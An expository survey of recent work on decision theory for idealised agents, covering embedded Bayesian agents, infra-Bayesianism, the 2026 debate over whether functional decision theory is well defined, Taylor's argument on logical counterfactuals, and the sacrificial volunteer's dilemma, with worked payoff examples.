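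Wyeth and colleagues also showed that a computer can approximate these strategies as closely as one likes but can never determine how close an approximation is. This may be why Kosoy and Pathak still called the grain of truth problem open in October 2026, despite "some recent progress using reflective oracles". They want a natural class of strategies, and their own work aims at algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

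An agent of this kind also treats its own choice as independent of everyone else's. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, even if they are exact copies. So the theory solves the problem of mutual prediction but doesn't produce the cooperation that FDT and UDT are meant to produce.

In 2026 Wyeth lost a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo about the speed of AI progress. Wyeth now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, and so was turning to research that might produce results sooner. MIRI gave much the same reason for closing its team in 2024.

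### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, let the agent treat its own choice as evidence about others. All of them have posts at Google or Google DeepMind. None lists MIRI as an affiliation, but their work builds on reflective oracles and on Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agency.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate, whereas the agent in Meulemans and colleagues' model has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. It predicts its own actions and observations, and each action is evidence about which universe it is in. If another agent in that universe is similar, the action is also evidence about what the other will do.

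Suppose the agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between copies faces the same payoffs, but thinks there is a probability s that the other player is a copy and will choose as it does, and that otherwise the two choices are unrelated. Cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by s, which is worth s × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the other player does. The agent therefore cooperates if s is above 0.1%, provided that its choice is not evidence about whether the other player is a copy.

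Meulemans and colleagues also explain why such an agent would expect others to be similar to it. Its prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. The agent therefore starts out expecting some similarity, without anyone having to draw a graph of logical dependence for it.

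Their main theorem is that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about itself and its similarity to others. Under further conditions, the agents converge towards equilibria that reflect how similar they really are. To meet the requirement that the hypotheses include the true universe, Meulemans and colleagues proved that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It is an alternative to a reflective oracle and, like AIXI, is an ideal that no computer could run exactly.

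The theory suggests that AI systems built from the same base model could cooperate without communicating or reading each other's code. Meulemans and colleagues note that the models underlying current AI agents, like the agents in their theory, predict both actions and observations. But the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. An agent's predictions become accurate for what actually happens, and an agent that always defects never finds out how others would respond if it cooperated. Two similar agents could therefore keep defecting because each wrongly believes that the other is different.

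These agents reason like followers of EDT, so they share its weaknesses. They would pay the sender of the termite letter and would refuse to pay Omega once the coin had landed tails.

### Comparison with updateless decision theory

| | UDT | Infra-Bayesianism | Embedded Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from experience | Depends on the prior | Yes | Yes, if the truth is among its hypotheses |
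| Needs logical counterfactuals | Yes | No | No |
| Pays in counterfactual mugging | Yes | Yes, if it can learn the game | No |
| Has a rule for resisting threats | No | No | No |

Both alternatives were designed for learning, where UDT is weakest, but their guarantees have limits. Kosoy points out that learning theory struggles with traps, meaning actions that do permanent harm, because an agent cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive. Demski and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in their work on tiling.

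Infra-Bayesian agents and embedded agents avoid logical counterfactuals in different ways. An infra-Bayesian agent has hypotheses about how the world responds to each policy, and tests them against what happens. It can learn that a predictor fills the box for people who take only one box, and it doesn't have to work out what would follow if a fixed program had a different output. An embedded agent considers only how likely each result is given each action. But a conditional probability is undefined if the condition has probability zero, so the agent must stay slightly unsure of what it will do. If it became certain that it would take $5 rather than $10, it would have no basis for judging the $10, which is close to the problem that Demski and Garrabrant described.

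Threats remain a problem for all three. An infra-Bayesian agent can secure its maximin payoff, but this assumes the other side does its worst. In Appel's example of the neighbours, Alice can guarantee herself only −20, because Bob might burn rubbish, whereas the ROSE value gives her 8. Nash equilibria in repeated games can also depend on threats, so the convergence results of Wyeth and colleagues do not rule threats out. Evidential reasoning might discourage threats between near-copies, since an agent that decides to threaten its copy should expect the same in return, but it does not protect against an opponent that reasons differently.

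## The 2026 dispute over whether functional decision theory is well defined

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs logical counterfactuals, unlike infra-Bayesian agents and embedded Bayesian agents. Its formula takes as given a graph of everything that depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. In 2026, people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, most of whom did not work for MIRI, argued over whether anyone could ever supply that graph.

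*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, a blog post from June 2026, says that the search for the best decision theory mattered most on LessWrong before the rise of deep learning. People hoped that knowing how an optimal agent decides would let them work towards a mathematical proof that an AI was aligned and would stay aligned as it reflected on itself. Such a proof needs a fully specified decision theory.

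### What an FDT agent would calculate

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to specify, step by step, what an FDT agent would do. It starts with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a traveller is dying in the desert and Omega will drive the traveller to town only if it predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. An agent whose algorithm pays ends up with 999, and one whose algorithm refuses ends up with nothing, so FDT should recommend paying. But the agent pays in town, where it can see that Omega has already rescued it.

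Pearl's "do" operation can be defined in two ways, which give different answers in this case. The first cuts the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act to a chosen value and keeps everything the agent has observed. The second also cuts the arrows and sets the act, but discards any observed facts downstream of it. The two definitions agree for physical causes, because an act's effects lie in the future and nobody has observed them yet. They disagree in a graph of logical dependence, where being in town is downstream of the algorithm's output and the agent can already see that it is in town. If the agent keeps that observation, paying only loses 1, so an FDT agent has to discard it.

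A definition of the operation must also specify whether to cut the arrows into the decision. This matters in a problem similar to the termite letter, in which an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does not prevent the death.

| | Keeps downstream observations | Forgets downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into the decision | Does not pay Omega | Pays Omega, does not burn the $10 |
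| Leaves those arrows in place | Does not pay Omega (this is EDT) | Pays Omega, burns the $10 |

The essay leaves open which of the two versions that pay Omega is better, and expresses doubt that either kind of agent could ever find such a proof.

### Where the graph comes from

*Operationalizing FDT* borrows the method statisticians use for ordinary causes to determine the graph. Suppose two predictors each forecast what an algorithm will do. Their forecasts tend to match, so learning one tells you something about the other. But once you know what the algorithm does, one forecast may tell you nothing more about the other. Such patterns, called conditional independence, limit which graphs can be right. Several graphs can fit the same pattern, but the author thinks real graphs have so many variables that one can usually rule out a false arrow.

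The method works only on facts that the agent is still unsure of, because a fact with probability 1 is independent of everything else. An agent that has already calculated the answer therefore has to forget it. It might do this by returning to a saved earlier state or, if it reasons by logical induction, by using the probabilities from an earlier step.

Another suggestion avoids forgetting by comparing proofs. Two facts are related if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs combined, because the proofs share steps. A reader asked how this could capture negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. The answer in the comments was that it can't, because a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. The essay would replace proofs with "heuristic arguments", which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, but nobody has shown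 that the resulting graphs match people's intuitions.

In the final recipe, the agent guesses the graph intuitively, tests it for conditional independence and revises it. The author acknowledges that a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. As it stands, the recipe can help a person analyse a decision problem, but a programmer could not implement it.

### Counting the same fact twice

FDT also inherits a problem from EDT that appears in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. The self-indication assumption, a popular view about such puzzles, says that an agent should favour possibilities in which more observers are in its position. Under this assumption, Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes.

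Suppose that each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She knows that after tails she will make the same choice at both wakings, so under EDT or FDT she credits her choice with both wins. She values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about $0.33, and accepts. But she wins $2 on half of all tosses and loses $3 on the other half, so she loses an average of $0.50 per toss. She has counted the second waking twice, in both the probability and the payoff. To win $1 at each waking after tails, she should risk losing at most $2 on heads, but this reasoning leads her to risk up to $4.

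*Operationalizing FDT* offers no elegant solution, but uses the same patch as for EDT, which is never to update on observations. Beauty then keeps her probability of 1/2, values the bet at −$0.50 and refuses it. She may still learn from logical arguments to some extent, but she must then treat a sum she works out in her head differently from the same sum on a calculator, a boundary the author calls "arbitrary and ugly". One reader saw nothing unfortunate in the patch and regarded probabilities as a lossy abstraction anyway. But an agent that never updates on observations is stuck with its prior, which is the weakness Demski has been trying to fix in UDT.

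The author accepts these problems because CDT does badly in cases like the following. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a green button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000, and it loses $1 for each copy that presses. All three copies will do the same thing, so pressing is worth $997 and not pressing is worth nothing. A CDT agent still doesn't press, because its own press would secure the $1,000 only if exactly one of the other two copies pressed, which cannot happen among identical copies.

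Readers wondered whether choosing at random would solve the problem for CDT. In a version with a $5 prize, the best rule is to press about 89% of the time, which yields about $2.16. One commenter calculated that if the others followed this rule, a CDT agent would do better by never pressing, but another found a mistake in the arithmetic. Once the mistake is corrected, the agent does equally well whether or not it presses, so CDT permits the best rule but gives no reason to follow it.

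### Taylor's argument

The strongest criticism came from Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who helped devise reflective oracles. Writing as jessicata (2026), Taylor argued on 26 October in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that nobody can repair the theory. The title refers to the fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat, then find that none of them can do it. Taylor's criticism applies to the formula in the 2017 paper, not to UDT or to versions of EDT that treat logical facts as evidence.

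Taylor starts with a formal system that can reason about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computer programs. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is one such system. It has to be consistent, and it has to be able to prove what any program returns if the program does return something. A computational logical counterfactual is then a supposition of one of these kinds:

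- a program halts on some input, when in fact it runs forever;
- a program runs forever on some input, when in fact it halts;
- a program returns one output, when in fact it returns another;
- some other statement holds that provably and obviously implies one of these.

FDT requires supposing that a decision procedure returns outputs it does not in fact return. If a procedure returns "one box" on a certain input, the formal system can prove this by going through the procedure's steps. Adding the supposition that it returns "both boxes" on that input makes the system inconsistent, so it can prove any statement, as Schwarz had warned in 2018. Stronger axioms do not help, because they also prove the true output. Adding a false claim that a program halts does not make the system inconsistent if the system cannot prove that the program runs forever. This exception does not help FDT, because a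 procedure that returns a decision does halt.

Taylor claims that the problem of logical counterfactuals is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and that the difficulty is philosophical. Yudkowsky and Soares agreed that the problem was open but called it "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor also makes the stronger claim that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined and no one can adequately formalise it, because it needs them.

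The weaker claim is hard to deny. Soares and Fallenstein had already tried a graph-based method and a proof-based method in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), and neither gave MIRI a general solution.

The stronger claim depends largely on what counts as adequate. It is easy to write down a rule that assigns consequences to impossible suppositions, but the rule must not be arbitrary, or FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem will only repeat what the rule's author assumed.

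### Ways around the contradiction

One way to avoid the contradiction is to give up some other truth along with the program's real output. Kocurek's proposal, in which the agent temporarily reinterprets the symbols, does this coherently, but it is hard to choose the reinterpretation. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates this with the paper's own example, a world in which 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. If all the other rules of arithmetic still hold, one can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 does not equal itself, and soon that no number does. If addition is instead a slightly different operation with an exception for this one sum, almost everything else stays the same. FDT does not specify which of these an agent should imagine. Some defenders accept that the answer varies with the question the agent is asking. People may reason this way, but it makes it harder to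 claim that there is a fact about what would follow.

Another idea is to edit the program rather than the logic. To suppose that procedure A returns 1, one replaces A with the number 1 wherever it runs inside a larger program. The result depends on how the larger program is written. Suppose that A in fact returns 0 and that the agent's payoff is always 5. A program that computes 5 + 1000 × A also returns 5, so it describes the payoff correctly, but replacing A with 1 changes the result to 1,005. Allowing replacements only in the original program, wherever some part of it is equivalent to A, prevents this but requires a definition of what counts as a part. The physical world is not written as a list of named procedures, so an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the behaviour of particles. Supporters point out that FDT faced that problem anyway.

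*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a parable from November, defends a more modest kind of counterfactual. A delivery robot in the asteroid belt guarantees the shortest route but takes an hour. The customer sues and presents a simulation in which the pizza, launched on a different course, arrives in 15 minutes. The robot objects that the simulation leaves out its programming, and that no accurate simulation that included it could show the robot choosing the other course. The judge accepts the customer's evidence because delivery robots themselves plan with limited simulations. A robot that tried to plan with a complete simulation would have to simulate itself running another simulation, and so on until the computer ran out of memory.

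The customer deserved to win, and the story shows that a deterministic agent can make sense of "if I had taken the other route". But the limited simulation works because nothing along the route depends on a prediction of the robot. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent. If the simulation leaves out only the agent, the prediction stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes, as under CDT. To get FDT's answer, someone has to decide that the predictor's model changes with the agent's choice, which FDT's graph was supposed to specify.

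An agent that has not finished calculating can also treat a false statement as possible. In a family of toy models called modal UDT, which predates Taylor's essay, an act is possible if the agent's logic cannot rule it out, so even a deterministic agent has several possible acts to compare. This suits idealised agents whose choices the logic cannot settle. For an ordinary program that halts, enough computation always eliminates the alternatives by revealing the real output. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* noted that Soto, in a 2023 draft report, had looked for an imaginary world with different logical facts that would remain stable however much computing power was applied. The draft also described why such a world seems metaphysically impossible.

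Some programs can cooperate without counterfactuals. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026), by the same writer as the pizza story, describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that searches proofs in order and acts on the first one that establishes what it should do. It should cooperate if there is a proof that the other program cooperates, and defect if a proof that the other defects comes before a proof that it defects itself. This program cooperates with copies of itself and defects against a program that always defects, but it does not exploit one that always cooperates. Unlike the FairBot of 2014, it would not automatically cooperate if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. It does not need to evaluate what would happen if it acted otherwise, but its designer had to write its conditions for this particular game, whereas FDT was meant to work out the right act in any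 game.

### The sacrificial volunteer

Even with a perfect account of counterfactuals, FDT would not fully determine what an agent does. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026), posted on 12 November, gives an example. A thousand identical, deterministic agents who cannot communicate must each either do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing.

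All the agents will make the same choice, so either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or no one volunteers and everyone gets nothing. No one volunteers, whichever of the main decision theories they follow.

Now give each agent a serial number from 1 to 1,000, which it can see but which has no effect on the payoffs. CDT and EDT agents still do not volunteer. loops thinks the same is true of FDT agents that choose one act at a time, because agents with different observations would treat their choices as separate. But Yudkowsky and Soares preferred the version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. One such policy is that only number 1 volunteers. An agent that does not yet know its number has a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting $1 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1:

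0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1 ≈ $999,000

Agents that could choose at random would do slightly worse. Their best rule is for each to volunteer with a probability of about 0.69%, which produces about seven volunteers on average and a one in a thousand chance of none.

| Rule | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|
| No one volunteers | $0 |
| Everyone volunteers | −$1 |
| Each volunteers with probability 0.69% | About $992,000 |
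| Only number 1 volunteers | About $999,000 |

Number 1 knows its number before it acts, and by following the policy it loses $1 that it could have kept. Its position resembles that of an agent in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. In Dai's puzzle of the two numbered copies, the best policy gave both copies $10, but here the best policy always makes one agent worse off than if no one had volunteered. FDT evaluates policies only by their average payoff, so which agent loses the money does not affect its recommendation.

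There are also a thousand equally good policies, one for each possible volunteer, and the 2017 paper does not say how to choose between them. As in Dai's puzzle, this is harmless only if all the agents break the tie in the same way. If the odd-numbered agents pick the highest-numbered agent as the volunteer and the even-numbered agents pick the lowest, agent 1 expects agent 1,000 to volunteer, and agent 1,000 expects agent 1 to. No one volunteers, so all thousand agents get nothing even though they all follow FDT.

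One commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether a good decision theory should let agents pick a number when they have no reason to prefer one, and suggested that they toss a coin instead. A coin toss would be fairer to number 1 but would cost each agent about $7,000. Agents with no source of randomness could not use it.

loops adds that an agent who already knows its number might not want to become a follower of FDT. Number 1 would refuse if it knew that the tie would go against it, and number 2 would be happy to join. Before the numbers are known, every agent would prefer that they all follow FDT.

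### Commitments to one's past self

Another 2026 proposal accepts that people in number 1's position gain nothing by paying, and no longer calls the payment rational. On this view, LessWrong's writers were studying which commitments an agent should make, which the proposal calls commitment theory, and mistook it for decision theory. Decision theory would still cover which choice is rational at a given moment, while commitment theory would cover when an agent should have bound itself to choose differently.

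A person cannot foresee every situation in which an earlier commitment would help, so the proposal recommends making one general commitment as soon as possible, which is to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who has made this commitment pays Omega for the ride to town out of loyalty to their past self. They may regret losing the money and even think paying is irrational, but they know Omega rescued them because they are the kind of person who pays.

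The proposal keeps nearly all of FDT's recommendations, including taking the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case. It drops the claim that this is a rational act, and any suggestion that the agent changes the past or helps other versions of itself. MacAskill and Schwarz could agree with much of it. Philosophers have defended similar ideas, such as Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", in which an agent carries out its plan even when the next step has become harmful.

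The general commitment sounds good by definition, but whether a particular agent gains from it depends on when the agent makes it. Number 1 gains if it commits before it sees its number and loses if it commits afterwards. The result also depends on how other people react. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* jokes that adopting FDT can backfire in the actual world because academic philosophers will think you are silly, which will make you sad. A commitment also cannot influence a predictor who examined the agent beforehand. According to the proposal, almost no one has predicted human beings accurately enough for this to matter, but that answer does not cover a program that someone copied before it made the commitment.

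Taylor's objection still applies to anyone who uses FDT's counterfactuals to value a commitment. The proposal treats the choice of counterfactuals as a separate question and suggests that an agent could use EDT instead. This works in the termite case if the homeowner commits before any letter arrives. At that stage, a commitment to pay is not evidence about termites, and it costs $1,000 whenever there are none, so an EDT agent commits to refusing. Early commitment therefore gives FDT's answer here without a graph of logical dependence. However, the writer who proposed commitment theory does not prefer it and thinks it fails in the end because no one can avoid metaphysics altogether.
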